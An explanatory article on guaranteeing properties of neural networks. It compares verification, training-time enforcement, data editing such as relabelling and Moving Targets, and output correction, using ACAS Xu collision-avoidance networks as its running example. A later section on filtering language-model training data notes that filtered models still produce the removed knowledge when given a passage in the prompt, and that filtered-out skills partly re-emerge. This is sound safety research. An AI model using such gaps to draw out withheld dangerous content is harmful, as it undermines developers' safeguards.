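# Guaranteeing chosen input-output properties of neural networks: training compared with data editing and output correction

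## What it means to guarantee a property of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train the network by supplying example inputs with their correct answers, and a program adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close. The trained network then has to handle inputs that no example covered. For most uses, a good score on a held-back set of test examples is enough reassurance, but some uses require a property to hold even for inputs that were never tested. A medical tool that proposes doses may have to keep them within a safe range for every patient, and a collision-avoidance system may have to avoid one particular piece of advice in every encounter of a certain kind, including encounters nobody simulated.

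Such requirements are called properties. Verification checks whether an existing network has a property, while enforcement produces a network that has it. A designer can enforce a property by editing the training data, correcting the finished network's predictions, or changing the training itself. Advocates of these approaches disagree about the trade-offs a guarantee requires and how much it fails to cover.

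### A network and its training

A neuron, the smallest part of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Much of the theory concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns $\max(0, z)$ for a sum $z$, so positive sums stay unchanged and negative ones become zero. Neurons side by side form a layer, and layers in sequence form the network $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the set of all weights and constants.

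Training requires examples $(x, y)$, in which the label $y$ is the correct answer for $x$, and a loss $L(f(x;\theta), y)$, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. Gradient descent then repeats one step many times. It runs a batch of examples through the network, averages the loss, works out how that average would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

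$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. There is no assurance that this ends at the best possible weights, though in practice it usually ends at good ones.

That step involves no rule about all inputs. In *SMILE*, a doctoral thesis on enforcing properties, Francobaldi (2026) argues that the gap would remain even with plentiful clean data and an optimiser that found the best weights. The network would still have only statistical assurance, and only in the region that the data cover. Testing has the same limit because a test set is finite.

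### A property from aviation

A property is a rule of the form

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad Q(x) \Rightarrow R(f(x)).$$

$Q$ is the input condition and $R$ is the output condition. A counterexample is an input that satisfies $Q$ but for which the network's output violates $R$, and a single counterexample refutes the property. A label, output or network is compliant if it satisfies the property.

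A much-studied case comes from ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. Its developers first stored the system's advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware. To replace the table, researchers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five numbers describing the encounter, and returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

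Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input condition is a box with these sides:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4° either side) |
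| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians (177.6°; head-on is 180°) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

At those speeds the gap closes in less than a second. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not come out on top. With $y_0$ for its score and $y_1$ to $y_4$ for the others,

$$R:\quad y_0 < \max(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4),$$

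so at least one other advisory has to score higher. The direction of the inequality follows Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, who let the highest score win, as most classifiers do. In the original networks the lowest score wins, so Katz and colleagues require that the score for "clear of conflict" not be minimal. The content is the same.

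The box covers fewer cases than the phrase "straight ahead and approaching" suggests. Angles run from −π to π, so a heading of at least 3.10 radians includes only headings on one side of exactly head-on. The mirror-image encounter, at −3.10, lies outside the box, so the property does not constrain the network's output there.

The rule also excludes one answer without specifying which of the others is correct. A network that always recommended "strong left" would comply with the rule but be useless. Leino and colleagues point out that many expert specifications are like this, and that the network still needs labelled examples to learn which permitted answer to choose.

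### One run or several, one neighbourhood or everywhere

The ACAS Xu rule is a trace property, meaning that a single run of the network is enough to show a violation. A relational property compares two or more runs, and monotonicity is the standard example. Suppose a network estimates the remaining useful life of a machine. If two inputs differ only in the machine's age, the older machine must not receive the longer estimate. Neither estimate alone can violate this rule.

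Properties also differ in reach. A local property concerns the surroundings of particular data points. An example is robustness around one image $x_0$: every image within distance $\delta$ of $x_0$ must receive the same class as $x_0$. A global property, such as monotonicity over all possible machines, does not depend on any data point. (The ACAS Xu rule is global too, although its box is small, because its designers fixed the box without reference to the training examples.)

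Global relational properties are the hardest to handle. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) describes the usual technique, which is to place independent copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network with a trace property. This at least doubles the number of neurons, and the search must cover pairs of inputs from the whole domain. Katz and colleagues tried it for a global form of robustness and succeeded only on small networks.

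Francobaldi lists several familiar requirements that do not fit the form at all: differential equations, privacy, explainability, and fairness criteria that compare statistics of whole groups.

### The training problem, and projection

With a property in hand, the task of training becomes a constrained one. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), in *SMLE*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x)\Rightarrow R(f(x;\theta))\ \text{ for every } x .$$

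The expectation is over the inputs and labels that the network will encounter in use. That distribution is unknown, so the average over the training set serves as an estimate. Because the objective is an average, violating the property on rare inputs barely changes it, whereas the constraint forbids even rare violations. Labels can also directly conflict with the property. For example, past hiring decisions may contain discrimination that a fairness rule prohibits, in which case a network that satisfies the rule must fit the data less well.

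Much of the work on this problem relies on one geometric operation. To project a point $p$ onto a set $C$ of compliant points is to replace it by the nearest member of the set:

$$\Pi_C(p) = \arg\min_{p' \in C} \lVert p' - p \rVert^2 .$$

The point can be a label that the designer corrects before training, an output that is corrected while the network is in use, or the full list of weights.

For an encounter inside the ACAS Xu box, the network might return 0.9 for "clear of conflict", 0.7 for "strong left" and less for the rest. The nearest compliant scores are 0.8 for both "clear of conflict" and "strong left", with a tiny amount added to "strong left" so that it ranks first. Projection replaces the forbidden answer with the runner-up, which may or may not be the right one.

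Projecting a label or an output is a small problem, involving five numbers in this case. Projecting the weights is a larger problem because the compliant set then consists of all $\theta$ for which the property holds on every input. There are as many unknowns as weights, and a separate constraint for each of infinitely many inputs.

### Verification as a search for a counterexample

To check a property, a verifier looks for an input that refutes it:

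$$\text{is there an } x \text{ with } Q(x) \text{ and not } R(f(x))\,?$$

For the ACAS Xu rule, this means a point in the box at which $y_0$ is at least as large as each of the other four scores. Simulation alone cannot show that no such point exists. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient because the inputs are continuous and faults can lie between the samples.

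What makes an exact answer possible is the shape of the ReLU. Each neuron either passes its sum on or returns zero. Once a verifier has fixed which of the two happens at every neuron, the whole network is linear, and standard linear programming decides whether a counterexample exists in that case. The trouble is the number of cases. With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, splits on a neuron only when it cannot avoid doing so. For the head-on property it needed 52,080 splits and just under eight hours in total to establish that none of the 42 networks tested has a counterexample. (They left out the three networks for a previous "clear of conflict" and 60 seconds or more until loss of vertical separation.)

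Reluplex did not prove every property. It found a real counterexample to the eighth, which restricts the advice after a previous "weak left", and it ran out of time on the seventh. A counterexample is sometimes evidence against the rule rather than the network. The second property failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the rule had not allowed for it.

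A verifier is sound if it never declares a violated property satisfied, and complete if it always confirms a property that holds. Exact methods are both, at least in theory. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is sound and complete, but they ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

Faster methods give up either soundness or completeness. Some compute a region that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the box. If the whole region meets the output condition, the property holds. If part of it does not, the property may still hold, because the region can include outputs the network never produces. These methods are therefore sound but incomplete. Others, known as adversarial attacks, use gradient methods to search for counterexamples. Any counterexample they find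 is real, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds, so they are unsound as verifiers.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a pool of seven attacks on small image classifiers and compared the results with an exact solver. The attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest counterexample by only 2 to 5 percent on average. That is excellent for a statistical estimate of robustness, but it fails as a guarantee for exactly those inputs whose nearest counterexample lies inside the radius while the one the attacks find lies outside.

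### Why verification is hard and enforcement harder

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the query is a conjunction of linear inequalities on inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu query fits because the box and the negated output condition ($y_0 \ge y_1$ and $y_0 \ge y_2$, and so on) are both such conjunctions. As with any NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, here by running the network once, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

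The proof turns logic into a network. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem: given $n$ clauses, each joining three true-or-false statements by "or", is there an assignment that makes all the clauses true? The network receives one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes a negation as $1 - x$. A clause with the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes

$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big),$$

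which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A last neuron adds up the clauses. An input that brings the total to $n$ exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

One step needs care. The inputs are real numbers, and if all of them equal one half, every clause sums to 1.5 and comes out true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but their expression,

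$$\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon),$$

is 0 at one half, which the range they allow for it does not exclude. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired this part of the proof. It also closed a second gap, in the argument that the problem is no harder than NP, where the original had assumed without proof that a real-valued solution can be short enough to write down. The theorem stands. An earlier version of the same work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the hardness already appears with a single layer and simple specifications.

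Enforcement adds a layer to the question. A verifier needs one input with a certain defect. A designer needs weights such that no input has the defect:

$$\text{is there a } \theta \text{ such that for every } x:\ Q(x)\Rightarrow R(f(x;\theta))\,?$$

Checking a proposed $\theta$ now requires solving a whole verification problem, not just running the network once. Questions of this form, "there is ... such that for all ...", belong to $\Sigma_2^P$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if one could solve any NP problem in a single step.

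Marro and Lombardi proved that one enforcement problem is complete for this class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. The problem is to make a ReLU classifier robust around a single input, using weights from a prescribed set of valid ones. The inputs have fixed precision, as digital images and ordinary floating-point numbers do. For comparison, they showed that finding a counterexample to robustness around one input is NP-complete.

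Without some restriction on the weights, the question would be trivial, since a network with all its weights at zero gives the same answer everywhere and is therefore robust. In practice, the demand for accuracy provides this restriction. The difficulty is in satisfying the property while keeping the network useful.

Whether $\Sigma_2^P$ problems are strictly harder than NP problems depends on the widely held but unproved conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Francobaldi writes that enforcement is strictly harder "unless P=NP", but P≠NP is not enough to establish this, because the levels of the hierarchy above NP could still be equal to NP.

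Both theorems also concern the worst case. The proofs construct networks from logical formulas, and training might never produce such networks. Reluplex solved most of its ACAS Xu queries even though the problem is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that the gap in difficulty will appear in practice too, because in logic the corresponding "there is, such that for all" problems are much harder for real solvers than plain satisfiability. This is a reasonable expectation, but the analogy can't be used to predict how much computation a particular network will require.

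### Three strengths of enforcement

Because of this difficulty, many methods provide less than a full guarantee. Francobaldi distinguishes three strengths of enforcement. Enforcement is guaranteed if no counterexample exists. It is certified if each prediction comes with either a certificate that the property holds for that input or a warning that it may not. It is heuristic if it makes violations rarer but does not rule them out.

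The amount of computation a certificate requires depends on the property. The ACAS Xu rule takes only a few comparisons to check whether the input lies in the box and whether "clear of conflict" ranked first. Deciding what to do after a warning is harder because, as Leino and colleagues note, a real-time system without a pilot cannot simply abort. Certifying robustness takes much more computation because it requires a search around every incoming input. Marro and Lombardi built a proof of concept that does this with an exact attack and flags the input if the attack succeeds. Each check is a problem in NP, so the designer avoids the harder problem of robust training. However, each prediction may require a slow search, and the designer must send flagged inputs to a person or a slower model.

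Some properties cannot usefully be guaranteed in full. For example, a classifier cannot be robust around every point of a continuous input space unless it always returns the same class, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close. For such properties, certification is the most one can reasonably ask for.

A designer can intervene at several points, and the choice of point limits how strongly a property can be enforced. The last column gives the strongest enforcement that Francobaldi records for each point.

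| Stage | What the designer changes | Strongest enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The examples (data editing) | Heuristic |
| Before training | The architecture, so that any choice of weights is compliant | Guaranteed |
| During training | The loss, through a penalty for violations | Guaranteed, for some methods |
| During training | The outputs, through a final layer that can only emit compliant ones (a constraint layer) | Guaranteed |
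| During training | The weights, through projection after gradient steps | Guaranteed |
| After training | The inputs, cleaned before the network receives them | Heuristic |
| After training | The predictions (output correction) | Guaranteed |
| After training | The weights of the finished network (repair) | Guaranteed, around chosen inputs |

Two of these entries come with conditions. A penalty in the loss gives a guarantee only if the search that measures the violations is sound and training reduces the worst violation to zero. With an unsound search, the result is heuristic. Projecting the weights gives a guarantee only if the procedure converges. Francobaldi and Lombardi cap the number of iterations to keep the computation manageable, and accept that a run may end without a guarantee.

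## The case for putting the property into the training data

Data editing changes the training examples so that they comply with the property, then trains the network in the usual way. It enforces the property only heuristically, but it is the least disruptive way to impose one. The designer edits the data once, before training, and leaves the loss, optimiser and architecture unchanged, so the same edited data can train a neural network, a set of decision trees or a linear model. The finished model runs as fast as an unconstrained one because it needs no check or correction while in use.

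Editing the data also works for rules that are hard to impose during training or on the outputs. The labels are a finite list of known values, so a constraint solver (a program that finds the best solution allowed by a set of constraints) can work on them directly, without a formula for the network. The rule may involve counts or either-or choices, which have no gradient, or it may link thousands of examples, as a quota does. Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*, point out that such rules are difficult for the other two methods. A penalty in the loss needs the linked examples together during training, which is a problem when training uses small batches. Output correction needs a representative population, or its distribution, at prediction time.

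### Relabelling

In the simplest form of data editing, the designer checks each training example. If $x$ meets the input condition but its label $y$ breaks the output condition, the designer replaces $y$ with its projection, the nearest label that satisfies the condition. For example, if doses must lie between 2 and 10 milligrams, a recorded dose of 12 becomes 10, and a recorded dose of 7 stays unchanged.

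A relational property constrains how labels relate to each other, so they can't be corrected separately. Suppose two records describe machines that differ only in age, and the labels give the five-year-old machine 10 months of life left and the six-year-old 12. This violates monotonicity, which here requires that the older of two otherwise identical machines have no more life left than the newer one. Changing both labels to 11 fixes the violation with the smallest total squared change. In a full data set, one machine may belong to many such pairs, so the solver has to adjust all the linked labels together.

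Researchers studying discrimination used relabelling early on. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, started from training data in which a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, had unlawfully influenced the labels. They wanted a classifier that was as accurate as possible without repeating the discrimination, which they measured as the difference between two groups in the share of people with the favourable label.

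Their relabelling technique, called massaging, first trains a ranker on the original data to score how likely each person is to have the favourable label. It then promotes the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group and demotes the lowest-scoring accepted members of the other group, in equal numbers, until the two groups' acceptance rates match. An ordinary classifier then trains on the relabelled data. For example, if each group has 50 applicants, with 20 accepted in the disadvantaged group and 30 in the other, five promotions and five demotions bring both groups to 25 and leave the total at 50. Because the ranker picks borderline cases, the edits disturb the rest of the pattern as little as possible.

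Like other criteria about whole groups, equal acceptance rates are not an input-output property, because two equally qualified applicants can still receive different answers.

### Adding compliant examples

Augmentation leaves the original examples alone and adds new ones that illustrate the property. Francobaldi describes it as a pair of transformations, one for the input and one for the label:

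$$D' = \{(\tau_{\text{in}}(x),\, \tau_{\text{out}}(y)) : (x,y)\in D\}.$$

Training then uses $D$ and $D'$ together. (If $D'$ replaces $D$, the designer is sanitising the data, as in relabelling.) For example, if a classifier's answer should not depend on an object's orientation, the input transformation rotates the picture and the label transformation leaves the label unchanged. If the network has to outline the object instead, the label transformation must rotate the outline with the picture.

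The method depends on knowing the right label for each new example. A designer could draw thousands of extra encounters from the ACAS Xu box, but would need a source other than the rule, such as the original lookup table, for the correct advisory in each one.

### Alternating between training and solving

Plain relabelling picks the compliant label nearest to the original, whether or not the model can learn it. The method of Detassis and colleagues, called Moving Targets, lets the solver take account of what the model has managed so far. Let $y^*$ be the vector of original labels, $y$ the model's current predictions on the training set, and $C$ the set of compliant label vectors. The procedure runs as follows:

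1. Train the model on the original labels.
2. If the predictions break the rule, ask the solver for new labels $z$ that balance closeness to the originals against closeness to the predictions:
$$z=\arg\min_{z\in C}\Big\{L(z,y^*)+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}L(z,y)\Big\}.$$
3. If the predictions already comply, ask instead for the compliant labels closest to the originals within a distance $\beta$ of the predictions.
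4. Train on $z$, and return to step 2.

The number $\alpha$ sets the balance in step 2. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow without limit, the predictions stop mattering and the method reduces to plain relabelling.

Suppose there is one training example with an original label of 0.2, the model currently predicts −0.8, and outputs must be at most −1 or at least 1. Plain relabelling changes the label to 1, the allowed value nearest to 0.2. With squared error and $\alpha = 1$, the solver instead chooses −1, because the objective is $1.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.48$ for −1 and $0.8^2 + 1.8^2 = 3.88$ for 1. The label −1 is further from the original label but closer to the model's current prediction.

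Detassis and colleagues tested the method on seven public data sets with 150 to 92,650 examples, using a laptop and 15 rounds of alternation. The solver's problem does not include the model, which keeps it manageable. On the largest data set, the solver had to make the classes nearly equal in size across 74,120 training examples. This problem is NP-hard, but the solution time remained reasonable.

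In an income prediction task, a measure of racial disparity had to fall to a fifth of its value in the training data. The network came close to this limit, and its accuracy on the training data fell only from 86.7 to 84.1 percent. Forcing equal class sizes on red wine ratings lowered accuracy much more, from 70.9 to 50.6 percent. Most of that loss was unavoidable, since even the closest labels that satisfied the rule matched the original ones in only 52.5 percent of cases. A designer can make this comparison before training to find out how badly a rule conflicts with the data. On two of the seven data sets, the network's predictions were still well outside the limit after the last round.

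Detassis and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee compliance in general, even on the training set. The model may be unable to produce any compliant vector of predictions, and even if it can, ordinary training may fail to find the right weights.

### Why compliant data do not make a compliant network

Satisfying the property on every training input would not prove that the network always satisfies it, because the training set is finite. A grid with ten points along each side of the five-dimensional ACAS Xu box has 100,000 points, and one with a hundred points per side has ten billion. A finer grid narrows the gaps between examples but still leaves inputs out. If the designer also knew a limit on how steeply the network's outputs can change, compliance on a fine enough grid could prove the property. But that limit depends on the trained weights, and editing the data does not supply it.

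In one experiment, Detassis and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, directly on the nearest compliant labels and let the trees grow to any depth. The forest was flexible enough to comply on the training data, but its measure of violation was between 1.35 and 5.2 times as high on the test data, depending on the data set. Networks trained on relabelled data also produce measurable violations.

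More data would not always help, because a continuous function that fits the labels may have to break the rule between data points, even when every label complies. Suppose the input $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and the output must always be at most −1 or at least 1. The labels are −1 to the left of $x = 0.5$ and 1 to the right, so they all comply. A ReLU network is continuous, since it only adds, multiplies and applies a continuous function. If its output is −1 at one input and 1 at another, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is 0 somewhere between them, which breaks the rule.

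The violation also covers more than a single point. Two ReLU neurons are enough to build the function

$$f(x) = -1+\frac{2}{w}\Big[\max\big(0,\,x-0.5+\tfrac{w}{2}\big)-\max\big(0,\,x-0.5-\tfrac{w}{2}\big)\Big],$$

which stays at −1, climbs to 1 over a stretch of width $w$ around 0.5, and stays there. If the training inputs nearest the middle are 0.49 and 0.51, then $w = 0.02$ gives zero training loss, yet every input strictly between those two is a counterexample. Relabelling has nothing to correct here, because all the labels comply. Moving Targets has nothing to correct either, because all the predictions on the training set comply. Adding more examples near 0.5 forces the climb to be steeper, but the climb never disappears.

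A continuous function that satisfies this rule must stay on one side for every input. The best such function returns 1 everywhere (or −1 everywhere), which is wrong for half the inputs. With inputs spread evenly, its mean squared error is 2, compared with $w/3$, or about 0.007, for the function above. Training on the compliant labels therefore strongly favours the network that breaks the rule.

The trouble comes from the gap in the set of allowed outputs. A dose range has no gap, so a continuous fit can move from one compliant label to another without leaving the range, although nothing in the data prevents it from overshooting between examples. The ACAS Xu rule is an intermediate case. Suppose that "clear of conflict" scores 0.8 at two training inputs, while "strong left" scores 1 and "strong right" 0 at the first, and the reverse at the second. Both labels comply. Halfway between the inputs,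 a network that blends the labels gives 0.8 to "clear of conflict" and 0.5 to each turn, so "clear of conflict" scores highest, which the rule forbids. A continuous network could avoid this by raising a third advisory on the way, but compliant labels at the two inputs do not guarantee that it will.

### When editing the data is enough

Francobaldi separates two considerations that help a designer decide whether more than this is needed. One is whether the data already agree with the property. A machine's condition only gets worse with time, so records of machine life should largely follow the monotonicity rule, apart from noise. Enforcing the rule can then make predictions more accurate, especially when data are scarce. When the data conflict with the property, as past hiring decisions may conflict with a fairness rule, the designer should expect a compliant model to score worse on test data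 drawn from the same records.

The choice also depends on how much harm a rare violation does. An estimate of machine life is still usable if it violates monotonicity slightly, but a large violation may lead to a missed breakdown and rescheduled maintenance. In hiring, a single violation can keep a qualified person from getting a job, and a regulator may demand formal guarantees before the system is used.

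Data editing is a sound choice when the data agree with the rule and rare violations are tolerable. It is least suitable when the most labels have to change. The Alan Turing Institute cautions that relabelling can reduce accuracy when the new labels conflict with genuine patterns, and that telling a discriminatory label from a correct one requires ground truth or expert knowledge. A network trained on heavily altered labels also has to learn a pattern that the inputs may not support well, and it can violate the rule wherever it fails to learn that pattern.

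### Filtering the training text of language models

The largest current use of data editing is deletion. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a huge body of text. Developers can remove text on a dangerous subject before training, hoping the model never acquires the corresponding ability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version, used in the final phase, deleted such documents only if a small classifier also flagged them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. On questions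 about the removed subject, the filtered models scored at chance level when they rated each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. The advantage of token filtering grew with model size, even though the classifier that chose the tokens disagreed with its reference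 labels 11 percent of the time.

These results are strong, but they are statistical. No one has defined "lacks dangerous knowledge of biology" with a precise input condition and output condition, so researchers measure an average score on a fixed set of questions. A model that scores at chance on four-option questions still answers a quarter of them correctly. A property over all inputs would be violated by a single prompt that drew out the forbidden content, and O'Brien and colleagues found a whole class of such prompts. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

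A model can also learn a skill when every example of it has been deleted from the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can arise from data that has passed a filter. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, have since shown that this kind of transfer happens in chess. They trained models only on games without a check, which is a direct attack on the king. At the first check in unseen games, these models ranked the move that was played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained without the filter.

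In the same study, a language model with 7 billion weights was trained on text from which the filter had removed 97 percent of the material on Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, against 76 percent for an unfiltered model. Once it was trained on the full data, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability. This is compatible with the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues observed, because their 300 million tokens were only about 0.055 percent of the original training text.

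Filtering has similar limits when developers adapt a finished model with a smaller set of examples. *DataShield* (2026) reports that removing the riskiest fifth of 10,000 such examples made unsafe answers rarer, but some models still ended up much less safe than before the adaptation. Developers therefore combine filtering with other safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of the Beam language model filtered its training text, then trained it on data about the principles it should follow.

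## The case for correcting outputs or repairing weights after training

Editing the data does not guarantee what the model will do on an input nobody anticipated. Output correction handles such inputs at run time. A small program, the corrector, checks whether the input and the network's output together violate the property. If they do, it replaces the output with one that satisfies the property.

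A major advantage of output correction is that it requires no proof about the network. A verifier must account for all inputs at once, whereas a corrector handles one known input and one known output. If the corrector's code is right, every answer the system returns complies with the rule, even if training went badly. The guarantee still holds after the network is retrained, and a new rule requires changing only the corrector. For example, a hospital that lowers its maximum dose can change one number and enforce the new limit the same day. The method also works on networks far too large for any verifier.

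### Correction by projection

The standard correction is projection. A dose range only requires clipping, as it did for labels, and a linear condition on several outputs, $c\cdot y\le d$, is almost as easy. Francobaldi derives the smallest shift that restores compliance, and it gives the formula

$$y' = y-\frac{\max(0,\;c\cdot y-d)}{c\cdot c}\;c .$$

Suppose a network forecasts a quantity for two consecutive days, and the second forecast may exceed the first by at most 4. The network returns 10 and 16. With $c=(-1,1)$ and $d=4$, the excess is 2 and $c\cdot c$ is 2, so the corrected forecasts are 11 and 15. With several linear conditions there is no such short formula, but finding the correction is still a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

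Rules with either-or choices are much harder. For example, a classifier may attach several labels to one input, such as the drugs to prescribe to a patient, with certain pairs of labels forbidden. The network gives each label a score (its log-odds) and includes every label whose score is positive. Among the sets with no forbidden pair, the most likely is the one with the highest total score.

Suppose drugs A, B and C score 2, 3 and 2, and B clashes with both A and C. Keeping B, the highest-scoring drug, gives a total of 3, but keeping A and C gives 4. With many labels and clashes, these choices affect one another, and the general problem (maximum-weight independent set) is NP-hard. Francobaldi and Lombardi point out that the corrector has to solve such a problem for each input, which made some predictions thousands of times slower in their tests.

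### Self-correcting networks

Leino and colleagues built a corrector for classifiers that usually avoids this difficulty because it deals only with the order of the scores. The input condition can be any condition a program can decide for a given input. The output condition consists of comparisons such as $y_0<y_1$, joined by "and" and "or". Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form. The method does not cover the tenth, which sets a fixed limit on the score for "clear of conflict".

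The order below the top class can matter too. ACAS Xu has imperfect sensors, so it averages each advisory's score over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability, and issues the advisory with the best average. It can therefore issue an advisory that ranks second or third in one of those states.

The corrector is an extra layer at the end of the network, and it works as follows:

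1. Check the input and the scores against every property. If they comply, return the scores unchanged.
2. Otherwise, collect the output conditions of all properties whose input condition holds, and rewrite them as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons that must all hold, and satisfying one alternative is enough.
3. Move to the front of the list every alternative that places no class above the network's original top class.
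4. Take the first alternative that some ordering can satisfy. To test an alternative, draw an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ whenever $i$ must score higher than $j$. A suitable ordering exists exactly when the arrows form no cycle.
5. Rank the classes in an order that respects the arrows, then hand out the original score values in that order, largest first.

If every alternative contains a cycle, the rules contradict each other at that input, and the layer returns a warning instead of scores.

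Leino and colleagues illustrate this with the second ACAS Xu property, which requires that "clear of conflict" not rank last when the intruder is distant and much slower. In their example, the layer selects the alternative in which "clear of conflict" ranks above "weak right".

| Advisory | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
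| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

The layer's guarantee is about the top class, and "weak left" stays on top. The correction is not always the smallest one available, since swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and "strong left" would also have satisfied the rule and changed less.

### Why the top class survives

Leino and colleagues prove that the corrected scores keep the network's original top class in first place if at least one permitted ordering puts it there. They call this property transparency.

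Suppose such an ordering exists. It satisfies at least one alternative on the list, and that alternative has no cycle and no arrow pointing at $t$. Step 3 puts all alternatives without an arrow pointing at $t$ first, so the search in step 4 stops at one of them.

What remains is to show that the ranking in step 5 begins with $t$. The layer gives each class an adjusted score,

$$v_j=\min\{\,y_i : i=j\ \text{ or }\ i \text{ must rank above } j\,\},$$

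and sorts the classes by $v$ from high to low. If two classes tie, the one with the shorter chain of arrows above it goes first. Whatever must rank above $i$ must also rank above anything below $i$, so an arrow from $i$ to $j$ ensures that $v_j\le v_i$, and the sort respects every arrow. Nothing has to rank above $t$, so $v_t=y_t$. Every other class has $v_j\le y_j<y_t$. Hence $t$ comes first and receives the largest score.

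Correction therefore never turns a right answer into a wrong one, as long as the rule always permits the right answer. If the rule forbids the top class, as when "clear of conflict" ranks first in the head-on encounter, the same sorting step puts the runner-up first, as projection would.

### How self-correction compares with safe training

Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART, a training method that penalises violations in the loss. They used two tests, the 45 ACAS Xu networks and Collision Detection, whose network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The Collision Detection test has 500 local robustness properties, each for a small box around one input.

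| | Original | ART | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: networks with all their properties guaranteed | 9 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| ACAS Xu: accuracy | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Collision Detection: properties guaranteed | 328 of 500 | 481 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Collision Detection: accuracy | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The test labels for the ACAS Xu accuracies came from the original networks, because the original training data are not public. Those networks therefore score 100 percent by construction, and ART's loss of almost six points measures disagreement with them, not with the lookup table they approximate. None of the test points required a new top advisory, so the result confirms that the layer does no harm where its correction is unnecessary, but it does not measure how good the corrected advice is.

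On Collision Detection, the layer behaves much like a lookup table. For any input inside a box, it returns the answer that the network gave at the box's centre. This is a good way to satisfy 500 rules about 500 known points, but it doesn't improve robustness outside the boxes.

A third test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 families of five. The rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same family. An ordinary network broke this rule on about 98 percent of inputs. The layer removed every violation without changing the top class, as the theorem implies.

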